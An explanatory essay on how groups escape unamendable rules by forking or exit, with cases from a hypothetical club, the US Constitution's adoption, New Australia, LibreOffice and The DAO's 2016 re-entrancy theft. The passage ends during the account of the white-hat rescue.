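# Forking and exit as routes around unamendable rules

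## What it means to leave a rule that cannot be amended

An entrenched rule is harder to change than the ordinary rules around it. An unamendable rule is the extreme case, because no procedure inside the system can lawfully change it. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that 17% of the world's constitutions had unamendable provisions between 1789 and 1944, compared with 27% of those enacted from 1945 to 1988 and 53% of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. Clubs, companies and computer networks can have such rules too. A group can escape an unamendable rule by refounding, which means leaving together and setting up a successor institution under altered rules. The refounding is a fork if the successor copies the old institution's rules, and usually its records, before diverging from it.

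### A club with a frozen clause

Suppose a club has 100 members and $1 million in its treasury. Clause 7 of its charter caps spending at $50,000 a year, and another clause bars any vote from ever changing clause 7 or that other clause itself. A two-thirds vote can change anything else. The clubhouse roof now needs $200,000 of work, and 70 members want to remove the cap.

They can try to amend the rule. Seventy votes would carry any other change, but even a vote of 100 to 0 would not change clause 7. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns drafters of constitutions that even consensus in parliament, with strong popular support, might not be enough to alter such a provision. If legislators pass the amendment anyway, judges may strike it down. Roznai names India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil among the countries where this can happen.

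The 70 members can disobey clause 7. The treasurer signs a cheque for $200,000 and the roofers start work. But the clause stays in force, and any of the other 30 members can go to court over the money. Disobedience works only as long as nobody enforces the rule, and the 70 will face the same risk next year.

A member can resign on her own and be free of the cap immediately, but she gives up the clubhouse, the other members' company and her say over the treasury. The other 99 members are still bound by the cap.

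The 70 members can instead leave together and found a new club. They all resign on the same day, adopt the old charter word for word except for clause 7, which they omit, and take copies of the membership roll, the minutes and the accounts. They have neither amended nor broken clause 7, which is still in force for the 30 people who remain in the old club.

This works because clause 7 governs what the club can do, such as which votes count and which cheques are valid, but not whether anyone stays a member. So an unamendable clause binds an institution's procedures without itself restricting its members' choice to leave. Other rules may well restrict that choice: a charter can require a year's notice or make leavers forfeit any share of the treasury, and a state can hold people and territory by force. In the example, leaving is already expensive, because the $1 million belongs to the club and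 the 70 get none of it unless the 30, or a judge, agree to divide it.

The constitutional theorist Roznai starts from a distinction made by the French revolutionary writer Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès between constituent power (the people's power to make a constitution) and the constituted powers that a constitution creates, such as a legislature. Roznai places the power to amend somewhere between the two. The people delegate it to some body, and whoever delegates a power can also limit it. An unamendable clause limits the delegate in this way, but the original constituent power remains free of earlier constitutional rules and procedures. The French constitution of 1791 already recognised the nation's "imprescriptible right to change its constitution" and, in the same article, confined amendment to the means that the text laid down.

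Refounding by part of a group needs a weaker premise than an appeal to constituent power does. Constituent power replaces the constitution for everyone, including people who would have kept the old one, so anyone who invokes it has to explain why a particular crowd or convention counts as "the people". The 70 club members claim no authority over the 30, so they need only their own consent.

### Exit, voice and the fork

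The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* dealt with what people do when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* restates the two options. A discontented member can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which is voice, or leave, which is exit. Voice covers votes and protests as well as arguments. In the club, the attempt to amend is voice and the lone resignation is exit. Disobedience fits neither term neatly, because it may be a protest if done openly but is just evasion if done quietly.

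An unamendable clause removes the usual benefit of voice, since members can win every argument about clause 7 without changing the cap. Some of the reasons they don't leave at once can be found in a follow-up essay by Hirschman (1980), which corrected his own book and shared its title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He wrote that he had taken "the costlessness of exit too much for granted". A firm that has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs would have to do so again with a new one, so it complains before it switches. Members of a club have usually invested in each other in much the same way. Hirschman had also treated voice purely as a burden, but the protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people sometimes seek out the struggle for its own sake. Some of the 70 may likewise prefer fighting clause 7 to living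 without it.

Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, add forking to the options of exit and voice. In their sense, a group forks when it secedes and founds a new society on a modified copy of the institutions it is leaving, so that old and new have "a shared history but divergent futures". The term comes from open-source software, whose licences let anyone copy a program, alter it and publish the result. Berg and Berg argue that political institutions are open source in the same sense, because nobody owns the common law or the idea of a parliament.

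It is debatable whether this makes forking a third option, since the definition itself classes forking as exit. But 70 people who fork end up in a different position from 70 people who resign one by one. The group keeps its shared record, including who joined when and who owes what to whom, while someone who leaves alone starts without one. Forking also takes a good deal of voice, because 70 people cannot resign on the same day under the same new charter without first arguing about the date and the charter.

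### How a ledger splits in two

Forking is easiest to see in blockchains. The definitions here mostly follow *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide for lay readers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A blockchain is a ledger of who paid what to whom, and many computers each keep a copy. The network adds entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry visibly breaks the links that follow. A node is one computer in the network, and a full node stores the entire chain and checks that every transaction obeys the rules. Miners publish new blocks and earn new coins for doing so. In most early systems, they compete to publish each block by racing to solve a computational puzzle. Ethereum, the blockchain at the centre of later events, had miners in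 2016 but has since replaced them with validators, who put up coins as a deposit. Users hold their coins through a wallet, which NIST (2026) defines as software or hardware that stores a user's private keys and signs transactions.

Some blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold and send funds according to their code. The nodes that run a contract must all reach the same result, which then goes into the ledger, so the contract cannot look up outside information itself. If it needs a share price or an election result, an outside service called an oracle must supply it.

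Full nodes, rather than an official, enforce the rules of an open blockchain. Each one runs software that tests every incoming block and rejects those that break the rules. Nobody can edit everyone else's software, so a rule change takes effect only to the extent that people choose to install it. Yaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change.

In a soft fork, the new rules are tighter than the old. Their example is a network that cuts its maximum block size from 1 megabyte to 0.5. Nodes running the old software still accept the smaller blocks, because half a megabyte is under their limit too, so the network can avoid splitting. The club's equivalent would be a majority that decides to spend no more than $25,000 a year. Members who still follow clause 7 would have no grounds to object, because spending within the new limit also complies with that clause.

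In a hard fork, the new rules permit something that the old software rejects, such as a 2-megabyte block or, in the club's case, spending $200,000 on a roof. A soft fork can add a prohibition but cannot simply lift one, so removing a prohibition generally requires a hard fork. If every participant installs the new software, the old rules fall out of use and the hard fork has the same effect as an amendment. If some refuse, two networks run side by side, each rejecting the other's blocks. A lasting division of this kind is called a chain split, and Ethereum went through one in 2016.

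Suppose Mara owns 10 coins when the chain splits after block 100. Both branches contain blocks 1 to 100, so both record her 10 coins.

| Moment | Mara's balance on the old-rule branch | Mara's balance on the new-rule branch |
|---|---|---|
| Block 100, the last shared block | 10 | 10 (the same coins) |
| Block 101, the first after the split | 10 | 10 |
| Block 102, after she pays a shop 4 old-branch coins | 6 | 10 |

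The last row assumes that nobody can copy her payment from one branch to the other. She then has two currencies and can spend each without affecting the other. She has twice as many coins, but they can be worth less in total than her original holdings. If a coin sold for $10 before the split, and afterwards an old-branch coin sells for $2 and a new-branch coin for $7, her holdings at block 101 have fallen from $100 to $90. Berg and Berg write that the relative value of the two currencies depends on the economic activity that later takes place on each chain.

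Their paper also distinguishes this kind of split from two other events with the same name. Miners sometimes publish rival blocks at nearly the same moment, and the network soon settles on one of them. Developers sometimes copy a blockchain's code and start an empty ledger, as the makers of Litecoin did with Bitcoin's code in 2011. They copied Bitcoin's rules but not its records, so owning bitcoin did not entitle anyone to litecoin.

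### Five things a fork needs

A fork needs a copy of the rules, a copy of the records, members who move, resources, and recognition by outsiders. This list is a synthesis. Berg and Berg do not give it themselves, but their cases are relevant to most of the items.

Software makes the rules and the records easy to copy. The club's 70 leavers would have to photocopy the minutes, and the 30 who stay might lock them away. Bitcoin's licence lets anyone copy and change its code, and every full node already holds the complete ledger. Because the blockchain is public, those who stay cannot withhold the records from those who leave.

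Copying the ledger gives every holder a balance on the new branch, but it doesn't make any of them use it. A payment network is not much use with few people on it, and Yiu (2021), in *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development*, notes that the size of a network can define its value to the people on it. This is a large part of why members usually stay together. Drawing them to a new branch can take money. Australia's colonial governments, which Berg and Berg treat as forks of Britain, competed for settlers by subsidising their passage.

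A software fork duplicates only some of a community's resources. A chain split duplicates coins, which a club cannot do with its $1 million, but it does not duplicate developers' hours or miners' machines, which can work on only one branch at a time. Berg and Berg cite research by Kwon and colleagues in which two coins both risked weaker security when they shared a mining method and miners could switch between them at little or no cost.

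Code cannot copy recognition at all. If a token stands for one dollar in a company's bank account, a split puts the token on both branches. There is still only one dollar, so the company has to decide which token it will redeem. Exchanges must decide which branch to list and under what name. The people who run oracles must decide where to send their data, and a contract on the branch they abandon that needs a price will not receive it. The club's bank faces the same problem when the 70 ask for an account in the old name.

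Even a fork with all five can fail. Berg and Berg's example is New Australia, which the labour leader William Lane founded in Paraguay in 1893 for white, teetotal colonists who would hold property in common. Lane had a charter, land, and an invitation from the Paraguayan government. New Australia and its offshoot Cosme together probably never had more than 350 people, and by 1897 New Australia had gone back almost entirely to individual ownership. Other writers blame scarce resources, Lane's dictatorial character or the colonists' selfishness. Berg and Berg answer that the British settlement of 1788 at Port Jackson, today's Sydney, had the same defects and survived, and they blame the rules that Lane chose to change. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly when the successful settlement began with convicts whom a government had shipped there, on land that the colonists took from its Indigenous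 owners. But their explanation does point to a risk for any group that leaves over a single clause, because that clause may have been useful.

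## Refounding before blockchains, from 1781 to open-source software

The first constitution of the thirteen American states, the Articles of Confederation, was nearly as hard to change as the club's clause 7. It took effect in 1781 and left Congress dependent on the states for most of its money. Under Article XIII, Congress had to agree to any alteration, which then had to be "confirmed by the legislatures of every state" (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024).

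Article XIII was entrenched rather than unamendable. The state legislatures could lawfully have changed anything in the Articles of Confederation, including Article XIII, but only if all thirteen agreed, so in practice any one of them could block a change.

### The import duty that one state blocked

In February 1781 Congress asked for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports, known as the impost, to pay off its war debt. Rhode Island's legislature was the only one to withhold its consent, and its refusal in November 1782 was enough to defeat the amendment. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) gives two main reasons. Some Rhode Islanders thought that a Congress with its own income would no longer depend on the states. Others objected to paying the federal debt at face value when speculators had bought much of it cheaply.

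Congress tried again in April 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years. The states in Congress voted nine to one for the plan, with Rhode Island against, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). Rhode Island's legislature agreed to the duty in March 1786, but two months later New York approved it only on conditions that Congress would not accept. Rhode Island got most of the blame, but each of the thirteen states had a veto, so winning over one opponent did not prevent another from blocking the duty.

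### Nine states instead of thirteen

On 21 February 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia for the "sole and express purpose of revising" the Articles of Confederation. Any changes were to take effect once Congress agreed to them and the states confirmed them. James Madison (1788) reprinted the resolution in *The Federalist 40*, one of a series of newspaper essays in favour of the new constitution.

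Rhode Island's legislature refused three times between March and June to send delegates. The party in power was paying off the state's own war debt in paper money that had lost most of its value, and it did not want a stronger Congress to interfere. Article XIII required every state to approve an amendment, and a state that would not attend was unlikely to ratify.

The delegates met from 25 May to 17 September and wrote a new constitution instead of a list of amendments. Its Article VII replaced the old approval requirement with an easier one.

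| | Amending the Articles (Article XIII) | Adopting the Constitution (Article VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Congress, then state legislatures | Specially elected state conventions |
| How many states | All 13 | 9 |
| Which states the result binds | All 13 | Only those that ratify |

The last row shows why this was a refounding. Nine states could not amend the Articles for the other four, but they could set up a new union among themselves, much as the 70 club members could. Under the Constitution, the new government also took on the old one's debts. Madison thought the clause on debts might be there partly to reassure foreign creditors that the new United States would pay what the old one owed.

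The Constitution was only a loose fork of the Articles of Confederation, because the states that left kept the name and the debts but rewrote many of the rules. Madison played this down by describing the changes as an expansion of principles already in the Articles, but admitted that they gave the new system "the aspect of an entire transformation of the old".

The new amendment rule required approval by three-quarters of the states, with two exceptions. One barred amendments that would affect the import of enslaved people before 1808. The other, which still stands, says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. The old rule had given every state a veto over any amendment, and the founders kept a narrower veto in this second exception.

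### Two states outside the union

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the Constitution in June 1788, and Virginia and New York followed by the end of July. The new government began on 4 March 1789 with eleven member states.

North Carolina was one of the two missing. It had readily approved the amendments that Congress proposed to the Articles, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in North Carolina* (2023), so it did not oppose all reform. But in the elections for its ratifying convention, opponents of the Constitution outpolled supporters two to one, according to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of the state. The convention met at Hillsborough and resolved on 2 August 1788 not to ratify without prior amendments. Murray's *Fayetteville Convention of 1789* lists fears about the federal courts and the state's weak economy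 among the reasons. The day after the vote, James Iredell, a leading supporter of the Constitution, wrote to his wife that they were "for the present out of the Union" (quoted in Kickler, *North Carolina Ratification Conventions*).

A second convention, at Fayetteville, ratified the Constitution on 21 November 1789 by 194 votes to 77 (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *North Carolina Chronology, 1663–1790*, 2023). By then Congress had sent the states twelve amendments, ten of which became the Bill of Rights. The Hillsborough convention had asked for amendments before ratification, so this probably helped, although supporters had also campaigned hard between the two conventions.

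Rhode Island held out longer. In March 1788 its legislature put the Constitution to town meetings instead of a convention, and voters rejected it 2,714 to 238. Those figures overstate the opposition, because supporters in Newport and Providence boycotted the vote. A year later, as the new government started up, a Providence town meeting complained that the state was "unconnected with any State or sovereignty on earth".

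The complaint shows how this case differs from the club, where the 30 who stay behind still have a working institution and $1 million. Once eleven states had left the old Confederation, nobody kept it running for the other two, so it disappeared even though Rhode Island had refused to leave.

Congress then made it expensive for Rhode Island to stay out of the new union. By August 1789 Providence and Newport were petitioning for exemption from the tonnage duties on foreign ships (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Rhode Island Chronology, 1772–1790*, 2023). Congress gave the state until 15 January 1790 to call a convention or face economic sanctions. Two days after the deadline, the state's upper house tied on whether to call one, and Governor John Collins broke the tie in favour. The convention met in March but adjourned without voting on the Constitution.

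On 18 May the US Senate passed a bill to ban trade between Rhode Island and the other states by land and sea. Offenders would forfeit their goods, pay a $500 fine and face up to six months in prison. The bill would also have required Rhode Island to pay $25,000 towards the old Confederation's expenses. Providence, meanwhile, had authorised its delegates to join Newport and other towns in seeking Congress's protection if the convention failed to ratify, so the state was close to splitting. The convention ratified on 29 May, by 34 votes to 32.

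It is hard to say how much the threats influenced Rhode Island's decision to ratify. The ruling party had opposed the Constitution largely to protect its paper-money scheme, and by September 1789 it had finished settling the state debt. After that, its leaders wanted a way to ratify without appearing to reverse themselves. But they also feared economic or military intervention, and since ratification passed by only two votes, the trade bill may well have mattered. Either way, Rhode Island was hardly choosing between two working unions.

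### The charge of illegality and Madison's answers

The legal objection was that Congress had told the delegates to revise the Articles, and the Articles laid down how to do that. Rhode Island's legislature suggested the lawful alternative in April 1788, when it wrote to Congress that the useful parts of the Constitution could be added to the existing Confederation. It said it was willing to let Congress regulate commerce. The offer was credible, since Rhode Island had approved both the second impost and a temporary power over commerce two years earlier. Still, it would have sent every change back to the thirteen legislatures.

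Madison admitted in *The Federalist 40* that the delegates had departed from their instructions on this point. His general defence was that their commission set an end, an adequate government, and a means, revising the Articles, and that the means should give way if the two conflicted. He also argued that the convention had only made a proposal, which had no force until the people approved it, and that their approval would wipe out any earlier irregularity. Americans had used informal committees and conventions to resist Britain and to write their state constitutions, so he thought it was too late to start insisting on strict procedure.

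Madison said surprisingly little about the unanimity rule itself. He called it absurd to subject twelve states to the "perverseness or corruption of a thirteenth", noted that the people behind one earlier veto made up a sixtieth of the population, and dropped the subject because critics had seldom pressed it. This is a good argument against having such a rule, but it doesn't show that states which had agreed to the rule were free to ignore it.

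Five days later, writing as Publius in *The Federalist 43*, Madison returned to the problem and asked how some of the parties could replace a compact without the consent of the rest. He first appealed to necessity, arguing that political institutions exist for the safety and happiness of society, and that society may sacrifice them to those ends. His second argument was legal. In many states only the legislature had ratified the Articles, so they had no more authority than a treaty. A breach of one article of a treaty breaches the whole treaty and frees the other parties to declare it void, and the states had broken the Articles many times.

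The appeal to necessity is close to the idea of constituent power and raises the same problem of who speaks for society. The treaty argument is less demanding, because it only has to show that each state was free to leave. But it would have freed Rhode Island on the same terms, and it doesn't explain why the states that left should keep the name and the common property. It also didn't give each citizen a choice, because the states were the parties that left, and a majority of delegates in each state bound everyone else, by a margin of two votes in Rhode Island.

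Madison was vaguer about the states that might stay out. He wrote that they would have no political relation with the new union but that the moral relations would remain, and he hoped for moderation on one side and prudence on the other. The Senate passed its trade ban a little over two years later.

### What New Australia copied and changed

The American founders kept their population and changed its government. William Lane, whose colony in Paraguay failed, tried to select his population as well. He required applicants to speak fluent English and excluded anyone with a record of disloyalty to the labour movement.

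The main thing Lane copied from Australia was an ethic its workers called mateship. Berg and Berg quote a passage from his 1892 novel in which two shearers pool their earnings, even if one makes forty pounds and the other falls sick and makes nothing, and each takes what he wants without explaining. Lane's main change was to property, which the colonists were to hold in common, dividing any surplus equally regardless of age, sex or ability.

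Yet the shearers in the novel share wages that employers pay them. In Australia, mateship worked alongside private property and employment, among small groups of men who had chosen each other. In Paraguay, it had to replace private property and employment for hundreds of people.

The trouble started on the first voyage, when the colonists lost most of the cutlery because nobody looked after common property. Barter with the local Guaraní people caused constant friction because it was unclear who had the right to trade away shared goods. Existing settlers resented having to give each newcomer a pound of flour and half a pint of treacle. The colony grew little food, and within a few years drinking and the theft of cattle and horses were growing problems. The formal charter was to take effect only when 500 colonists had arrived. The population probably never reached that number, so the charter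 may never have come into force.

Lane himself left in May 1894 and founded a second colony, Cosme, 72 kilometres to the south. Cosme brought back wages almost immediately, paying Paraguayans to clear its woodland. One colonist called this the thin end of a wedge that would break up the brotherhood. The second fork had restored one of the rules that the first was set up to escape. The settlers who remained gradually took up Spanish and local habits and merged into rural Paraguayan society.

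### Permission to copy, given in advance

Madison had to argue that the states were free to leave, and Lane needed a government to offer him land. Programmers who want to fork an open-source project already have permission, because its licence lets them copy and alter the source code, which copyright would normally prevent. The right to fork is part of the definition of open source (Nyman and Lindman, 2013). Dissenters don't have to prove that the project's leaders broke a compact or that there was an emergency.

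Some licences also contain a rule that forks cannot escape. The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone alter a program, but anyone who distributes the altered version must use the GPL too. A group that forks a project can replace its leaders and voting rules, but changing the licence generally takes the consent of everyone who holds copyright in the code. In a project with hundreds of contributors, that consent can be harder to get than the unanimous approval of the states that Article XIII required.

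The licence also covers only the code. A project may have other assets, such as a name, a web address, some money and a few machines. *Producing Open Source Software*, a handbook on running such projects, explains that the formal owner of each asset decides what happens to it in a split. Disputes over ownership can go to court as a last resort, though the handbook describes this as extremely rare.

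Permission to fork can affect a project even if nobody uses it. *Governance without rules*, an article on opensource.com, argues that the possibility of a fork makes people look harder for a solution that everyone can accept. Open-source projects can therefore manage with very light formal governance. In Hirschman's terms, exit strengthens voice here, but only if the threat to leave is credible, which depends on whether enough developers would go.

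### How often software forks come from disputes

Two studies counted the reasons for forks and got very different results. Nyman and Mikkonen (2011), in *To Fork or Not to Fork*, searched SourceForge, a site that then hosted more than 260,000 open-source projects, for programs whose descriptions contained the word "fork". For the period from late 1999 to the end of 2010, they found 566 programs that the developers said were forks, and could identify a motive for 381. Nearly half of these 381 added features or tailored the program to a particular group, such as dance studios or astronomers. Just over a quarter had technical motives, such as making the program run on another operating system. Smaller numbers revived abandoned projects, dealt with licence problems, adapted programs to a language or country, or were experiments.

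The researchers had expected many forks to come from quarrels, but Berg and Berg report that community disagreements and breaches of trust together accounted for 4 of the 381, about 1%. They compare this with Viseur's 2012 study of 26 larger and more mature projects, in which governance problems or cultural differences drove 46% of the forks (about 12 projects) and technical motives drove 42% (about 11).

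Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of project each study examined. Most forks on SourceForge seem to have come from newcomers who adapted somebody else's program, not from a team that had split. A program with one maintainer has hardly any governance to rebel against, whereas people in a large project can fight over its leaders, sponsors and shared reputation.

The SourceForge figures also rely on what developers chose to write in a short public description. Someone who has fallen out with a project leader may write only that the new version has more features, and Nyman and Mikkonen acknowledge that disputes could have gone unmentioned. They also assigned each fork a single main motive, so a quarrel would not be counted if a technical change was recorded instead. Viseur's sample could overstate disputes, if larger projects attract attention partly because of public rows. His sample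 is the closer comparison for a group trying to escape the way an institution is run, but it has only 12 cases.

### LibreOffice leaves OpenOffice

The office suite OpenOffice.org was forked over its governance. Sun Microsystems sponsored the project, and Oracle took it over when it bought Sun in January 2010. Volunteers and other companies contributed, but they could not vote to remove the project from its owner's control. Schoonmaker (2012), in *Forking digital inclusion*, attributes the fork to the power relationships among this community, Sun and Oracle.

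In September 2010 a group of contributors set up The Document Foundation, a body that no single company would own, and launched a copy of the suite under the name LibreOffice. They had the right to copy the code, but Oracle owned the suite's original name. They invited Oracle to join them and donate the name, but Oracle declined.

The new project therefore had to persuade people that a program with an unfamiliar name was the continuation of one they knew. It had help from the organisations that package the Linux operating system for users and choose which office suite to include. Several of the largest switched to LibreOffice within a year, so many people moved to the fork without having to decide to. In practice, these organisations had recognised the fork, and Oracle could not veto their choice. Fifteen months after the split, the LibreOffice developer community showed no sign of stagnating.

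Oracle gave up its commercial version in 2011 and passed the OpenOffice code and name to the Apache Software Foundation, another non-profit, which continued the program as Apache OpenOffice. The old name and the developers who had left Oracle's project ended up in separate organisations, each with a lawful copy of the original code.

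## The DAO and the theft through its exit function, April to June 2016

Open-source licences let dissenters copy a project's code but give them no share of its money. In 2016 The DAO, an organisation on the Ethereum blockchain, let any member leave with both a proportional share of the treasury and a working copy of the institution.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to manage its funds and votes. One such organisation, named The DAO, launched in April 2016 as an investment fund without managers. DuPont (2017) traces the design to Slock.it, a small blockchain company that began work on it in June 2015. Slock.it's Christoph Jentzsch set out the rules in a white paper, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization to Automate Governance* (2016).

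### Tokens, votes and curators

From 30 April to 28 May 2016, anyone could send The DAO ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive tokens that carried votes and a claim on the fund. For the first two weeks 100 tokens cost 1 ether, and the price then rose in steps to 1.5 ether. By the end The DAO held 11.7 million ether, about 15% of all ether in existence. This was worth roughly $162 million, according to DAO Wiki, a guide written for token holders. Much of the dollar value came from a recent rise in ether's price. *Distributed Governance*, a law review article, reports that one ether rose from about $0.90 in December 2015 to nearly $15 in May.

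Token holders decided how to spend the money. One would propose paying a contractor, and the others had at least 14 days to vote, with one vote per token. A proposal passed if yes votes outnumbered no votes and turnout reached a minimum, or quorum, of 20% of all tokens plus a third of the fraction of the fund requested. A request for a tenth of the fund needed a turnout of 23.3%, and a request for all of it needed 53.3%. Votes against a proposal also counted towards turnout, so opponents could accidentally help it pass. For example, a tiny request failed if holders of 11% of the tokens voted yes and nobody else voted, but passed if holders of another 10% voted no.

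The white paper described a risk it called the majority robbing the minority. A bloc with 54% of the tokens could meet the highest quorum alone and vote the whole fund to itself. Jentzsch's remedy was to let the minority leave with its ether before the payment went through. But token holders who weren't paying attention would not leave in time, so The DAO also had a curator, which kept a list of the addresses The DAO could pay. Eleven people controlled the curator account, and any five of them together could operate it. Their job was to block malicious proposals, not to judge whether an investment was good.

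The curators had no say over departures. They kept a list of proposals that could go to a vote, but DAO Wiki explained that a proposal to split off under a new curator was exempt from it. Varma's *The SEC and The DAO* accused the US Securities and Exchange Commission of misrepresenting facts in its report on the fund. It quoted a passage that described votes as limited to proposals on the curators' list, which was true of spending but not of splits.

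### What no vote could change

Nobody could edit the contract once it was on the blockchain. Its source code, published on Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum's records, shows that members could alter little. They could vote to change the deposit for making a proposal, up to 1% of the fund, but not the minimum voting periods, the quorum formula or the procedure for leaving. The base quorum of 20% could fall by half if 25 weeks passed without a valid vote, or sooner if the curator chose, but nobody could change the halving rule.

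The curator's address was also permanent. The white paper presented the power to vote for a new curator as a check on the old one, but the deployed contract had no function for changing the address. Even a unanimous vote for a new curator could only create a second DAO, which the voters would then have to join.

The DAO could adopt new code only through a function called newContract, which sent all the ether to a different contract. Using it took an ordinary 14-day vote, a turnout of 53.3%, and the curator's approval of the new address. The old contract would stay on the blockchain with the same rules and no money. This was a refounding rather than an amendment, and unlike the club's 70 leavers, those who left would take the entire treasury. At the minimum turnout, holders of just under 27% of the tokens could move everybody's ether, and anyone who objected would have to leave before the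 transfer.

The function did not carry over the record of who held which tokens, so the new contract would have had to reconstruct it. It also left behind the surplus that late buyers had paid above the original price. That surplus sat in a separate account called extraBalance, which held about 275,000 ether in late May.

### How a member left

Members of The DAO could not withdraw their ether directly. To get it back, they had to split the DAO, a procedure that DAO Wiki's *How to split the DAO* explained in detail. The steps below combine that guide with the time limits in the source code.

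1. On day 0 she filed a split proposal that named a new curator, usually herself. It asked for no ether and needed no deposit.
2. For at least 7 days, anyone who wanted to leave with her could vote yes. There was no quorum, and no votes could not stop the split.
3. On day 7 she called a function named splitDAO. It created a new contract, known as a child DAO, sent her share of the ether there and cancelled her old tokens. Others who had voted yes had 27 days to follow her.
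4. The child DAO then went through its own 27-day creation period, during which nobody could make proposals.
5. From day 34 she could propose that the child DAO pay its ether to her. That was a spending proposal like any other and took another 14 days, so she had her money on day 48 at the earliest.

The 7-day period was set shorter than the 14 days for spending proposals so that a member who disliked a proposal had a week to notice it and could still move her ether into a child DAO before the payment.

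A member who had bought late, at 1.5 ether for 100 tokens, could take out only about 1 ether by splitting, because the surplus stayed behind in extraBalance. Nobody could file a split proposal before the sale ended on 28 May, so no ether could have come out through a split before 15 July. Members who wanted to leave sooner could sell their tokens on an exchange if they found a buyer.

Members could fork The DAO by splitting off into a child DAO, but the child ran the same code as its parent. A split freed a member from the majority and the old curator, but not from the original voting periods, quorums and programming errors. She could escape those only by moving her ether out of the child DAO, which took another vote.

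### The warning of 26 May

Two days before the sale closed, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016), in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"*, listed seven ways the rules could go wrong. They asked the curators to approve no proposals until someone had fixed the rules.

One problem was that voting blocked exit. Once a token holder voted on a spending proposal, either way, she could not change her vote, sell her tokens or split until voting closed. If the proposal passed, she could then withdraw only her share of whatever ether was left. Someone who thought a proposal was bad could leave within the first week at no risk, or vote no and risk losing some of her ether if it passed. Mark and colleagues expected opponents to keep quiet or leave while supporters, who had no reason to leave quickly, voted freely, so that bad proposals would look more popular than they were. In open-source projects,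 the possibility of a fork can make people listen to one another, but The DAO's rules made members choose between voting no and staying free to leave.

A large investor could exploit this by casting a block of yes votes at the last moment, when it was too late for anyone to get out. One investor had already put in 888,888 ether, enough for 7.7% of the votes. An attacker could also collect votes on a harmless proposal with a long voting period, which the contract capped at eight weeks. Those voters could not leave until the period ended, so they could not escape a hostile proposal with a shorter deadline.

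The other main problem affected members who did leave. Splits were public, so an attacker could follow a member into her child DAO. If he brought more tokens than she had, he could vote down every proposal to pay her, although as curator she could stop him from taking her ether. If she split again, he could follow her again, and perhaps demand a ransom.

DAO Wiki said this was not a serious issue, because only people who had voted yes on a split could join it. A member could look at the votes after the deadline and call splitDAO only if no larger holder had voted yes. The source code supports this, since it lets only the parent contract put new holders into a child DAO. Checking the votes would have protected a careful member's ether, but an unwelcome yes vote meant she had to start again with a new proposal and wait another week. Mark and colleagues objected that such defences required unusual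 technical skill and diligence, and that many token holders wrongly believed they could withdraw whenever they liked.

They proposed letting anyone withdraw ether directly and immediately, an idea that the designers of later DAOs adopted. They also suggested a delay between the end of a vote and the payment, so that people who had lost the vote could still leave, and a voting option meaning "no, and I withdraw if this passes".

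The attack three weeks later exploited a mistake in the code of the split function rather than any of these methods. The moratorium would not have prevented it, because a split needed no approval from the curators.

### Paying first and subtracting afterwards

On Ethereum, sending ether to a smart contract runs that contract's code. The recipient's code can call other contracts, including the one paying it, before the paying contract reaches its next instruction. Programmers call this re-entrancy, and it is dangerous when a contract pays someone before updating its records.

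The splitDAO function calculated a departing member's share of the ether from their token balance and sent it to the child DAO. It then paid any investment rewards due to the member's own address, and set their token balance to zero only after that. The attacker held tokens through a contract whose code responded to the reward payment, however tiny, by calling splitDAO again. The balance had not yet been set to zero, so The DAO paid the same share a second time.

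Suppose The DAO has 1,000 ether and 1,000 tokens, and the attacker owns 10 of the tokens. The attacker is entitled to 10 ether.

| Call to splitDAO | Attacker's tokens on record | Ether sent to the child DAO | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second, made during the first | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third, made during the second | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The attacker's code now stops calling the function. All three calls finish, the token balance drops to zero, and the attacker has received 30 ether for 10 tokens. If the function had set the balance to zero before paying the attacker, the second call would have failed because no tokens remained.

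The attack started with a split proposal titled "Lonely, so Lonely", which attracted little notice during its week of voting. On 17 June the attacker began to drain the fund. One chain of nested calls could repeat the payment only about 30 times before the contract would cancel the tokens. Just before that happened, the attacker's code transferred the tokens to a second account and reused them for another round.

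By the time the withdrawals stopped, the attacker had moved about 3.6 million ether, a little under a third of the fund. *If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (Reyes, 2019) puts the loss at $55 million.

According to Daian's *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016), the developers already knew about this type of mistake and had corrected it in a planned update. The correction covered only the function that paid rewards and would not have stopped the attack, because splitDAO still updated its records too late. Each function looked safe enough when a reviewer read it separately. In any case, the update was a new version of the code and could not alter the contract that held the money. Moving the ether to a repaired contract would have taken at least two weeks and votes from more than half the tokens.

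### The white-hat drain and the 27-day wait

About 8 million ether was still in The DAO, and anyone could now copy the attack. Hacking Distributed's blog post *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, published straight after the theft, pointed out that members could not protect their money by moving it to a child DAO, because the child had the same flaw as its parent and the attacker could follow them there and rob them again.

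On 21 June a group of white-hat hackers, who break into systems to protect them, drained most of the remaining ether. The Robin Hood Group, as they called themselves, included people from Slock.it and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. They used the same flaw as the attacker to move the ether into other child DAOs, intending to return it to the token holders.

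This kept the money from copycats, but the ether was still in contracts with the old code. Blockchain records also suggested that the original attacker had voted yes on other people's split proposals. Those votes could have given the attacker a way into the child DAOs that the rescuers were using.

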